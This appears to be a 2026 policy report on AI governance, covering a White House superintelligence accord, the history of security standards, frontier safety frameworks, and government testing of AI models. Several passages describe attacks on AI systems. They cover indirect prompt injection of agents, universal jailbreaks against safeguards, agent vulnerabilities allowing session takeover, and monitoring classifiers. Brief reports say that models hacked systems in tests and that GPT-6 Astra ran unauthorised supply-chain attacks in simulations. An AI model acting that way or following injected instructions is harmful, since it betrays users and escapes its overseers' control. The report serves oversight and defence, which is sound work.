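On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

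The Accord has four layers of control: "robust internal controls", an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The internal controls must monitor what a company's models can do, particularly with cyber, biological and chemical threats, and whether the models behave as intended. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a further requirement that models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models did roughly that during testing.

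The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed is not legally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

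The one possible route to enforcement is through the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps to lead the White House task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission could in theory accuse companies of deception over the Accord, as it has over their promises about data security. It would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise as loose as "robust" controls, but a missed date would be easier to show.

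The Accord initially had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and they agreed on five. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) reports the main ones, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them all.

| Layer | What the company promised | Date agreed in December | Closest equivalent in a bank |
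|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, and stop them from breaking into systems | Plan announced by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Everyday controls run by lenders and traders |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any faults | Formed by 31 December 2026 | Risk department and internal auditors combined |
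| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | External auditor |
| Committee of the board | Receive reports from all the others and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Audit or risk committee |

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways, by applying to a smaller group of companies and adding dates and an outside check. But the public still can't verify much of it, because the auditors report to the board committee and the four layers don't require a company to publish anything. The Accord also drops the commitment to protect model weights from theft, on which companies had scored worst. Its four layers cover only what models might do.

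### How banks divide the same work

Many banks manage risk using the three lines model. Lenders and traders, who take the risks, run the everyday controls. A separate risk department sets limits and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board, so that nobody reviews their own decisions.

The Accord gives one team the last two jobs, checking that the controls work and making sure the company fixes any faults. If team members help design a repair and later test it, they are checking their own work. A company could avoid this by splitting the team in two, and a large one may well do so, but the Accord doesn't require it.

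Banks also have government supervisors, who can read confidential records, order changes and impose penalties. An AI company that ignores its auditor under the Accord has to answer only to its own board and perhaps to the White House. Supervisors also set minimum levels of capital, the money a bank must have to absorb losses. A bank's auditors and directors can therefore compare its position with a legal minimum, while AI companies have no equivalent.

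### Who could audit, and against what?

Accounting firms and cybersecurity assessors know how to test whether a control works and how to handle conflicts of interest. Specialist evaluators such as METR know more about drawing dangerous behaviour out of a model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord needs both kinds of expertise but doesn't define who is qualified, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts.

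Desai worries that an evaluator will accept a narrow scope, test a few controls that it may have helped design, and issue a favourable report. Customers may then take the report as approval of the whole system. Her worry is reasonable, though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and stricter rules on qualifications could bring it business.

Vendors shopped around for lenient laboratories under the Common Criteria, which supports her argument. Under the Accord, too, the company chooses and pays its evaluator. Specialist evaluators also need the company's permission to test an unreleased model and may fear losing it after a harsh report. FedRAMP addresses part of this problem by leaving the final decision to a government official, but the Accord has no such step.

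It is even less clear what the auditors should measure a company against. They cannot pass or fail a company on the AI RMF. A company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 and still have a model that escapes its test environment. NIST has not written its security controls for AI developers. Desai mentions a newer option, in which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and a body called AIUC combine a SOC 2 security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. It might suit a business that sells an agent, but it was not designed around frontier model training.

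Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" by the company, so the company sets its own standard. If a developer set up software to review a tenth of what its models do on a research cluster, the auditor could confirm that it does so and issue a clean report, even though nobody had checked the other nine-tenths. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which might produce a shared minimum, but the companies would still be writing it themselves.

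The December dates make this harder. Companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so companies and auditors will have to agree on the scope of the work before either knows the standards. An auditor who starts at the end of December could not finish a SOC 2 Type II audit, which covers several months, before the board committees meet in January, so the committees will probably see plans and early findings. The first real evidence about the Accord should come later in 2027, if the companies choose to release it.

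### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These commitments are voluntary, like the American ones. Wang and colleagues summarise them as better risk management, more accountability and enough openness for outsiders to follow what a company is doing.

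In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed AI Safety Commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body. Their commitments included setting up safety teams and testing their models.

China also has binding rules. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads enforcement. These requirements give Chinese officials a formal check that the Accord does not give American officials, but the Measures mostly concern banned content, discrimination and personal data. A registered chatbot's answers on politics may have been examined closely, but registration is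 little evidence that its developer has tested it for help with biological weapons or can protect its weights from theft.

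## How does company practice get into government standards?

Government security standards often begin as one company's practice. IBM designed the DES encryption algorithm before NIST adopted it. Company practice also shaped Britain's code for managing information security, American guidance on networks and software, and the new rules on frontier AI. These standards tend to keep the company's safeguards but often lack the authority that enforced them. A company can order its staff to follow a rule or hold back a product that fails it, but a body that issues a voluntary standard has no such power.

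### A manual from an oil company

The standard behind OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate descends from BS 7799, a British standard from the 1990s. David Lacey, who managed security at Shell, drafted the original text, according to TechTarget's *David Lacey*. ISO27001security's guide *ISO/IEC 27002* traces the standard to Shell's policy manual. Lacey has credited Donn Parker, an American consultant who had collected about a hundred baseline controls for a group of large companies by the late 1980s. Shell's manual was private, so outsiders can't compare it with the standard line by line, and the account of the standard's origin depends on the memories of people who were there.

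The Department of Trade and Industry brought the material into public use. In 1993 it worked with the British Standards Institution (BSI) and seven large companies on a code of practice. BSI's *Information Security* (2002) names the companies as BOC, BT, Marks and Spencer, Midland Bank, Nationwide, Shell and Unilever.

Marks and Spencer backed the project after catching a fairly harmless virus that displayed a swear word on its screens, according to The Independent's *New guidelines to safeguard computer data*. The companies involved worried more that a virus in a supplier's system could reach all of its customers, because they now exchanged data with suppliers over networks. Marks and Spencer planned to write the code into its suppliers' contracts. The department estimated that security failures cost British business about £1.1 billion a year, half of it from fires, floods, power cuts and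 similar disasters. That helps to explain why the code's ten "key controls" included business continuity planning as well as virus detection.

Ministers later claimed much of the credit. In 1998 Barbara Roche told Parliament that her department had "spearheaded" the standard (Hansard, 1998). This is compatible with Lacey's role, since the department could have convened the group while the companies supplied the content. But the government did not rely on the code for its own purchases. When asked in December 1993 whether the trade department's contracts included the code, a minister replied that tenders followed central government's security standards, though a supplier's use of the code would be "evidence that security is taken seriously" (Hansard, 1993). The environment secretary, asked the same question that day, cited methods developed specifically for use within government (Hansard,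 1993).

BSI published the code as BS 7799 in 1995, with about 127 controls in ten sections. BSI labelled ten of the controls as key for everybody. Users and academics objected, and in the 1998 revision BSI dropped the label and told organisations to choose controls according to their own risks. The international standards bodies adopted the code in 2000 through a fast-track procedure.

The ISO27001security guide argues that the Shell manual and the early British code protected information in any form, including what employees know, whereas later editions focused increasingly on computer security. It also criticises the loss of the original "control objectives", which explained what each group of controls was meant to achieve. Only 34 of the 93 controls in the 2022 edition count as technological, so the first complaint is more about emphasis than coverage. Losing the objectives seems more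 serious, because a company that knows the purpose of a control can judge whether it needs that control.

### A standard that few companies wanted certified

BS 7799 spread slowly even though experienced companies had written it. Ezingeard and Birchall, in *Information Security Standards*, cite a 1996 survey of 1,452 British organisations in which very few had adopted the code or intended to. In another survey two years later, only a quarter of 1,000 respondents had heard of it, according to *Resistance and power in a security certification scheme* (Silva, Hsu and colleagues, 2016).

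The trade department tried to create demand with a certificate called c:cure, which it launched in April 1998 and supported with £1 million. Each c:cure auditor had to pass a personal assessment, whereas under ordinary certification an accredited firm could send any of its employees to do the audit. A former official recalled a target of 20 to 30 certificates in the first year and 60 in the second. The scheme had issued ten by July 2000 and closed that October.

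Silva and colleagues interviewed 14 people involved and found several causes. The tough assessments caused a shortage of auditors and raised prices. BSI sold the cheaper ordinary certificate while one of its divisions managed c:cure, and many companies could not tell which to buy. One security consultant said that an assessor from quality management asked for his clients' names and could not understand that his contracts forbade him to give them. The government advertised the scheme as the product of consultation with industry, but many companies saw it as imposed on them.

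However, companies may have used BS 7799 more widely than the small number of certificates implied. A bank's security chief told the researchers that his company followed the standard, required its partners to do the same, and had a contractual right to audit them, so nobody needed a certificate. No official count would have shown this use.

Ezingeard and Birchall later asked 18 British companies, 16 of them certified, why they had adopted the standard. Ten cited competitive advantage, and most of these sold IT services to customers who wanted proof of good security. Only one cited regulation. The sample drew heavily on the researchers' contacts and left out companies that had rejected the standard, so it is better evidence of why some companies wanted a certificate than of why most did not. Still, the answers suggest that adopters needed customers who would notice they had adopted the standard,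 as well as practical content in the standard itself.

### Google's network and zero trust

Lacey also helped found the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs who argued in the 2000s that a wall around the company network no longer gave enough protection. Most companies trusted any device inside the wall, so an intruder who got through could move freely. In 2009, hackers operating from China broke into Google and stole intellectual property. Google responded with a project called BeyondCorp, under which it stopped trusting devices just because they were on its office network.

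Suppose a Google employee opens an internal tool to look up a customer's account. The request goes to a gateway, which checks who the employee is, whether the laptop is on the company's list of managed devices, and whether it has current security updates. Rules then determine whether this person may use this tool on this laptop. The check is the same in the office and in a café, so an intruder gains very little by getting onto the office network.

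Google's engineers began publishing papers about the system in 2014, and the most useful parts described the problems they had running it. Device records came from many sources and contained typing errors and gaps, any of which could lock an employee out. Someone working only from the system's design would probably not have predicted how much depended on accurate device records. The engineers also simulated the new restrictions on employees' computers before enforcing them, to find out which programs would stop working.

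In August 2020 NIST published *Zero Trust Architecture*, SP 800-207. Its central principle, which Google had already applied, is that being on a particular network doesn't make a user trusted, and each request for access needs its own decision. NIST separated the component that makes the decision from the component that enforces it. It left the choice of technology open, so a company can use a gateway like Google's or divide its network into many small zones. This flexibility made the document usable by agencies with old equipment and acceptable to companies selling different products.

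NIST's short history of the idea credits earlier work by the Defense Department and the Jericho Forum, and people from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and a consultancy wrote the NIST text, so it is not Google's design under another name. Google's main contribution was to show that a very large company could work this way.

In May 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies, but not private companies, to plan a move to zero trust. In January 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set targets for agencies to meet by the end of September 2024. Among other things, each agency had to make at least one internal, login-protected system safe to use over the open internet. Agencies had about a year to make this change, which was very close to one that had taken Google several years.

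### Microsoft's process and the rule that lasted two years

Computer worms spread through Microsoft's products in 2001 and angered its customers. In early 2002 the company stopped most work on new Windows features while its developers looked for security flaws, and in 2004 it made a permanent security process compulsory. Developers had to work out how an attacker might misuse a feature before they built it, avoid programming functions known to cause flaws, and test the finished program with large amounts of malformed input. Before release, a security team reviewed the product and could hold it back.

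Steve Lipner, whose history of the Orange Book describes how outside evaluation failed, helped lead this work at Microsoft. He later became executive director of SAFECode, an industry association that publishes shared practices for writing secure software. NIST drew on Microsoft's process and SAFECode's guides for its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), first published in 2020 and revised in 2022. The SSDF lists its sources beside each practice, so readers can trace individual ideas from company to standard, which is impossible with Shell's manual.

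In Microsoft's final review, a separate team applied the company's criteria and could delay a very valuable product. Under the SSDF, an organisation is expected to define its own criteria for security checks and gather evidence that it has met them. A company with strict criteria and an independent reviewer satisfies that practice, but a company whose product manager writes lenient criteria and approves the result might satisfy it too.

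The government tried to use its purchasing to get suppliers to follow secure development practices. Biden's 2021 order called for this after Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. OMB issued the detailed policy in September 2022, and the White House approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*. Suppliers signed the form to attest that they followed certain practices. Lipner points out in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that these practices were only a subset of the SSDF, and that suppliers did not have to document how they met them.

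On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the software attestation requirement. It complained of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and said the policy had neglected insecure hardware, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Agencies may still use the form, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had already retracted a plan to write the form into federal purchasing regulations.

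OMB's claim that the form was burdensome is the weaker half of its case. Lipner writes that SAFECode did not find it especially burdensome, since any company with a mature security programme already does the work and keeps the records. SAFECode's members are mostly such companies, and a small supplier might well disagree. But Lipner also warns of a problem that would affect suppliers of any size. One form was valid for the whole government, and if each agency now writes its own, companies will spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on the software.

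"Unproven" is fairer, given the Defense Department's experience with self-assessment. The government could have checked a sample of the signed forms to see whether the practices were in place. Instead, abolishing the common form leaves it with less evidence.

### From company safety policies to law

The rules for frontier AI followed a similar route in much less time. METR proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024, 16 companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish their own policies and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later. According to METR, 12 companies had published policies by December 2025.

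The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and companies, researchers and campaigners contributed comments. In September 2025, California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks.

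| Element | Company policies that include it, out of 12 | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached | Company describes its thresholds; several tiers are optional |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Security goal that names the attackers to be stopped | Company describes how it protects unreleased weights |
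| Stopping if safeguards fall short | 9 for deployment, 8 for development | Company goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable | No duty to stop |
| Oversight | 12 | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Company describes its use of outside assessors; no compulsory audit |
| Updating the policy | 12 | Regular review | Yearly review, with reasons published for major changes |

The EU code adopted the companies' idea of capability thresholds almost intact but made it stricter. It requires measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the company's model has not yet reached. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for its policy, such as "meaningful uplift" to an expert who wants to build a weapon, because it considers the science young. Whether such a phrase counts as measurable will depend on the tests Microsoft attaches to it. xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models,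 rely more on numerical scores, which are easier to check but may measure the wrong thing.

The code also covers harmful manipulation, which means using models to influence people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Most of the twelve company policies do not treat this as a main danger, but Google DeepMind's does in the version published in September 2025, two months after the code. Company policies had influenced official rules, and by then the rules had also begun to influence the policies. OpenAI's 2026 governance document is a clearer example, because it borrows its headings from the code.

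California's SB 53 added measures that a company could not easily create for itself. It protects employees who report serious dangers, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, requires incident reporting, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

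The most important omission from SB 53 is a requirement to withhold a model if its safeguards are inadequate. A developer must only explain how it takes its risk assessments and safeguards into account when it decides whether to release a model. If a company's own policy promises to withhold unsafe models, that promise is legally binding, because SB 53 requires the company to comply with its policy. But the company can change the policy as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which SB 53 allowed as long as the company explained the change.

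These texts drew on much less operating experience than Google's or Microsoft's did. The early policies described capabilities that no model yet had, and Anthropic first activated its stronger protections only two months before the EU code appeared. The thresholds came mainly from forecasts and expert opinion. That may have been unavoidable, since waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the purpose, but legislators gave legal force to a method before anybody had much evidence of how well it worked.

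### What companies told NIST about AI agents

An AI agent uses a model to take actions, such as sending emails or changing files, as well as to produce text. NIST asked the public how to secure such agents (docket NIST-2025-0035) and received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026. Wallsten and Lam summarise the comments in *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

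Commenters most often asked NIST to extend its existing guidance. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several trade associations wanted additions to the AI RMF, SP 800-53 and the Cybersecurity Framework to cover agents. So did Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which does not sell agents. An extension would be cheaper than a new framework for a company that has already mapped its controls to SP 800-53. It may also be the better choice because companies already know the guidance. NIST had proposed overlays for agents before it asked for comments, so going ahead with them would not by itself show whether the comments had any influence.

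Many filers agreed that the main threat is indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads while working, and the model follows them instead of the user's. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and the Georgetown centre cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum therefore wanted at least one barrier outside the model. For instance, a company could use ordinary software to block any payment over £500 that a person hasn't approved, whatever the model outputs.

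Some requests came with a reason that other people can check, and others were closer to a preference or a product description.

| Filer | Request | Commercial interest | Support for the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition AI | Run agents in virtual machines, not containers | Sells coding agents | A technical reason: containers share the core of the host's operating system |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | Update the definition of a security incident | Sell models and agents | A gap in the present rules, which do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm |
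| Princeton researchers | Test agents' reliability | No product to sell | A gap between today's agents and the 99.9 to 99.999 per cent that critical infrastructure needs |
| Docusign | Human approval for consequential actions | Sells software for contracts | A scenario in which an agent renews a $1 million contract with no checkpoint |
| Okta | Give agents their own digital identities | Sells identity management | A proposed design |
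| GoDaddy | Base agents' identities on internet domain names | Sells domain names | A proposed design |
| Consumer Technology Association | Keep the guidance voluntary | Represents technology companies | A forecast of $450 billion to $650 billion in yearly revenue by 2030 |

Cognition's argument is the easiest to test. Containers separate programs that share one operating system, while virtual machines give each agent its own. A flaw in the shared system's core could therefore let an agent escape a container, but would not by itself let it escape a virtual machine. Researchers could run the same agents in both and compare how often they escape.

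The Princeton figures also give NIST specific reliability levels to work with. If they refer to success per action, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would fail about ten times a day at 99.9 per cent and about once every ten days at 99.999 per cent. A grid operator and a travel agency could reasonably choose different levels in that range.

The trade association's revenue forecast has no bearing on whether voluntary guidance would make agents secure. Docusign's scenario is plausible and identifies a decision that somebody should check, but data on how often this had actually happened with its customers' agents would have been much more useful.

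### Expertise or self-interest?

Critics of this way of writing standards worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape a rule to suit themselves at the public's expense. The companies that know most about agents or frontier models also gain or lose most from the wording. They rarely need to lie to turn it in their favor. An identity company, for example, may sincerely believe that identity is the central problem because its engineers work on it every day.

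Wallsten and Lam think the danger is clearest in agent identity. If NIST chose one company's design, every competitor would have to build to it, and that company would have a lasting advantage. Calling the standard voluntary would not help much, because courts might treat it as the measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers might demand it. ACT, which represents app developers, was the only filer to raise the effect on competition directly. It warned that guidance written with giant cloud companies in mind could shut out small companies.

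Older cases offer better evidence of actual influence. Vendors wrote some Common Criteria profiles to suit their own products, for example. The electricity industry's security standards are especially useful evidence because federal auditors could compare them with an outside benchmark, NIST's recommended practices, and found gaps. These gaps don't prove capture, since some of the missing practices may have been unsuitable for power stations.

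For AI, the evidence is mostly about lobbying. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk, and the text the European Parliament approved that year did not treat them that way. But the EU later imposed separate duties on the makers of such models, including those the code of practice explains. It is hard to show how much OpenAI's lobbying changed the result, because other companies and several governments also wanted lighter rules.

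Wallsten and Lam doubt that any one company could capture the agent standards at present. The filers include model developers, cloud providers, identity companies and makers of monitoring tools, and no group is powerful enough to dictate the framework. This eases concern about favouritism between companies more than concern about interests that nearly all of them share. A model developer and an identity vendor will disagree about who should build the safeguards, but both may prefer guidance that no regulator can enforce, and the trade associations in the docket asked for guidance of that kind.

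A loose standard doesn't prove industry capture either. Choi attributes NIST's loose frameworks to its earlier failures and to software itself, which he thinks is too varied and too hard to measure for uniform rules. If he is right, NIST would have written them even without industry lobbying. His explanation can be tested where measurement is possible. For example, if NIST can measure how often agents escape from containers and still declines to set a limit, his explanation looks weaker and industry pressure looks more likely.

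Companies' practical knowledge makes a standard usable, but it doesn't give others a reason to adopt it or justify letting those companies decide how strict it should be. The usual reply to the capture objection is that standards written without operators go unused. NIST's early documentation guideline supports this reply, as does the Orange Book's assumption that businesses would want mandatory access control. But engineers from computer companies commented heavily on the Orange Book, so it lacked input from customers and users more than from suppliers. Company involvement also didn't ensure wide use of BS 7799, which experienced companies wrote and most others ignored for years.

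Officials can partly separate knowledge from self-interest by asking how a recommendation would affect the business of the company making it. The Frontier Model Forum represents companies that build models, so its view that defences inside the model are not enough counts for more than the same view from CrowdStrike, which sells security software. SAFECode's defence of the attestation form is harder to interpret. SAFECode is an industry body defending a rule on its own industry, which seems to go against its interests, but large companies that already comply may welcome a rule that is expensive for smaller rivals.

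NIST can judge a company's proposal better from data than from the company's motives. A company that wants standards to require human approval for high-value actions could give NIST its logs in confidence, showing how many such actions its agents attempted, how many a person stopped, and how many of the stopped actions were real mistakes. If people approved 9,990 requests out of 10,000 and most of the ten refusals were errors, the control would be preventing very few mistakes. An independent laboratory could also repeat a company's tests on a competitor's product.

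The drafting record can also provide evidence. If NIST published a record of how it handled each comment on the agent guidance, like the one Sheila Brand kept for the Orange Book, anyone could check whether a limit was removed between drafts, who asked for its removal, and whether they gave a measurement to support the request.

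## What do governments and AI companies learn from testing models together?

Government staff who test a model themselves don't have to rely on the developer's description of it. Since 2023, officials in Britain and later the United States have tested frontier models, often before release, and told the developers what they found. Companies have fixed specific flaws as a result. The public learns much less, particularly in the United States.

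### The agreements

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The two sides would also research how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

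That counterpart, now called the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had been testing frontier models since November 2023. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and staff. They published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December, according to AISI's blog.

CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements provide for tests before release, further study afterwards and work in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of weapons if it refuses to discuss them. Staff from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS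 Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the companies had not released. The total is a poor measure of their depth, since a quick rerun and a months-long investigation might each count as one.

CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described both partnerships as ongoing. NIST said only that the new terms reflected the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI plan. NIST's stated purpose for the agreements had also shifted, from mostly safety in 2024 to an emphasis on national security and international competition in 2026.

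The Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website within a week, without explanation, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI.

### Two flaws in an AI agent

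In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and visit websites for a customer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account. CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version.

The team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the customer on other websites where the customer had logged in.

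At first the team thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more work, the team built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

A shorter test might have ended with a report of two harmless bugs. The work also needed specialists in conventional software security and AI, because the weakness was in the whole product, not just the model. An evaluator who only asked the model questions would probably have missed it. But CAISI found the flaws after release, when customers were already using the agent, so early access did not prevent the exposure.

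### Safeguards against misuse

AISI began a longer project with OpenAI in May 2025, testing safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to do biological harm. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again.

OpenAI gave the testers access to unreleased safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning its monitoring models wrote while assessing conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections so that AISI could examine others separately.

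AISI described its findings in more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI fixed faults in how it had configured the product and enforced its policies. It also retrained some of its classifiers, AI systems that sort content into categories such as harmful and harmless. AISI had found several universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many harmful requests, and OpenAI began using them to measure how well its monitoring worked.

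AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a new universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts. OpenAI had disabled bans for AISI's testers, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding.

Anthropic let US CAISI and UK AISI test early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found several kinds of weakness, some before release and some after, and Anthropic patched or improved the classifiers in response. One discovery exposed a class of weakness, so the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking a single attack.

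Anthropic supplied unprotected models, design documents, a record of known weaknesses and live classifier scores. Both companies concluded that ongoing work with deep access finds more problems than a single evaluation. Finding no problems in a short test with little access is therefore weak evidence that a model's safeguards work.

Both governments broadly support these accounts. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the in-depth access the companies gave the institute as necessary for its evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research and evaluations, carried out with AISI, for concrete security improvements.

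None of the four organisations gave figures showing how much the safeguards had improved, such as the share of attacks blocked before and after the changes. OpenAI also had more than 5,000 hours of testing from other campaigns, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the overall improvement came from AISI's work. The companies chose which tests to describe, and they had more reason to publicise a flaw they had fixed than one they could not fix.

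### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic needed government help to judge whether its models could assist someone building a nuclear weapon, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. It worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff tested Claude in a secure environment for a year.

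Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, generated hundreds of artificial prompts and tested the classifier on them. The NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

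The NNSA could not share its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Artificial prompts let them test the classifier without exchanging either.

In this preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. These figures are good, but they imply that the test had an unusual mix of prompts. With no false alarms, every error was a dangerous prompt that the classifier missed. These misses were 5.2 per cent of the dangerous prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been dangerous (3.8 divided by 5.2).

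Almost every conversation in real use is harmless, so a false-alarm rate too low for the test to reliably detect can still produce many false alarms. Suppose the test had 300 prompts, about 80 of them harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50 would have about a one-in-five chance of getting all 80 right, but it would raise about 2,000 false alarms over 100,000 harmless conversations on nuclear topics.

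The classifier did produce false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a portion of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no error rate.

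The project is still the clearest case of government and an AI company learning from each other. The NNSA supplied expertise that no private company could lawfully collect for itself. Anthropic supplied the engineering, along with a lesson from operating the system about false alarms that had not appeared in tests with artificial prompts. Anthropic planned to share the method with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could use it.

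### Results in public and in private

AISI publishes a good deal about named models, including some findings that are unfavourable to the companies that give it access. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines the results of two years of testing. In 2026 it also published evaluations of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services the real target relies on.

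In June 2026, the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing. He argued in a letter that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

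The restriction was either incomplete or short-lived. In July, AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. CAISI has also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Both are foreign models that CAISI could obtain without a confidential agreement. An American business can therefore learn more from its government about some Chinese models than about the newest American ones.

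### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order for a second testing channel, run mainly by security agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set it up. NIST has only a consulting role.

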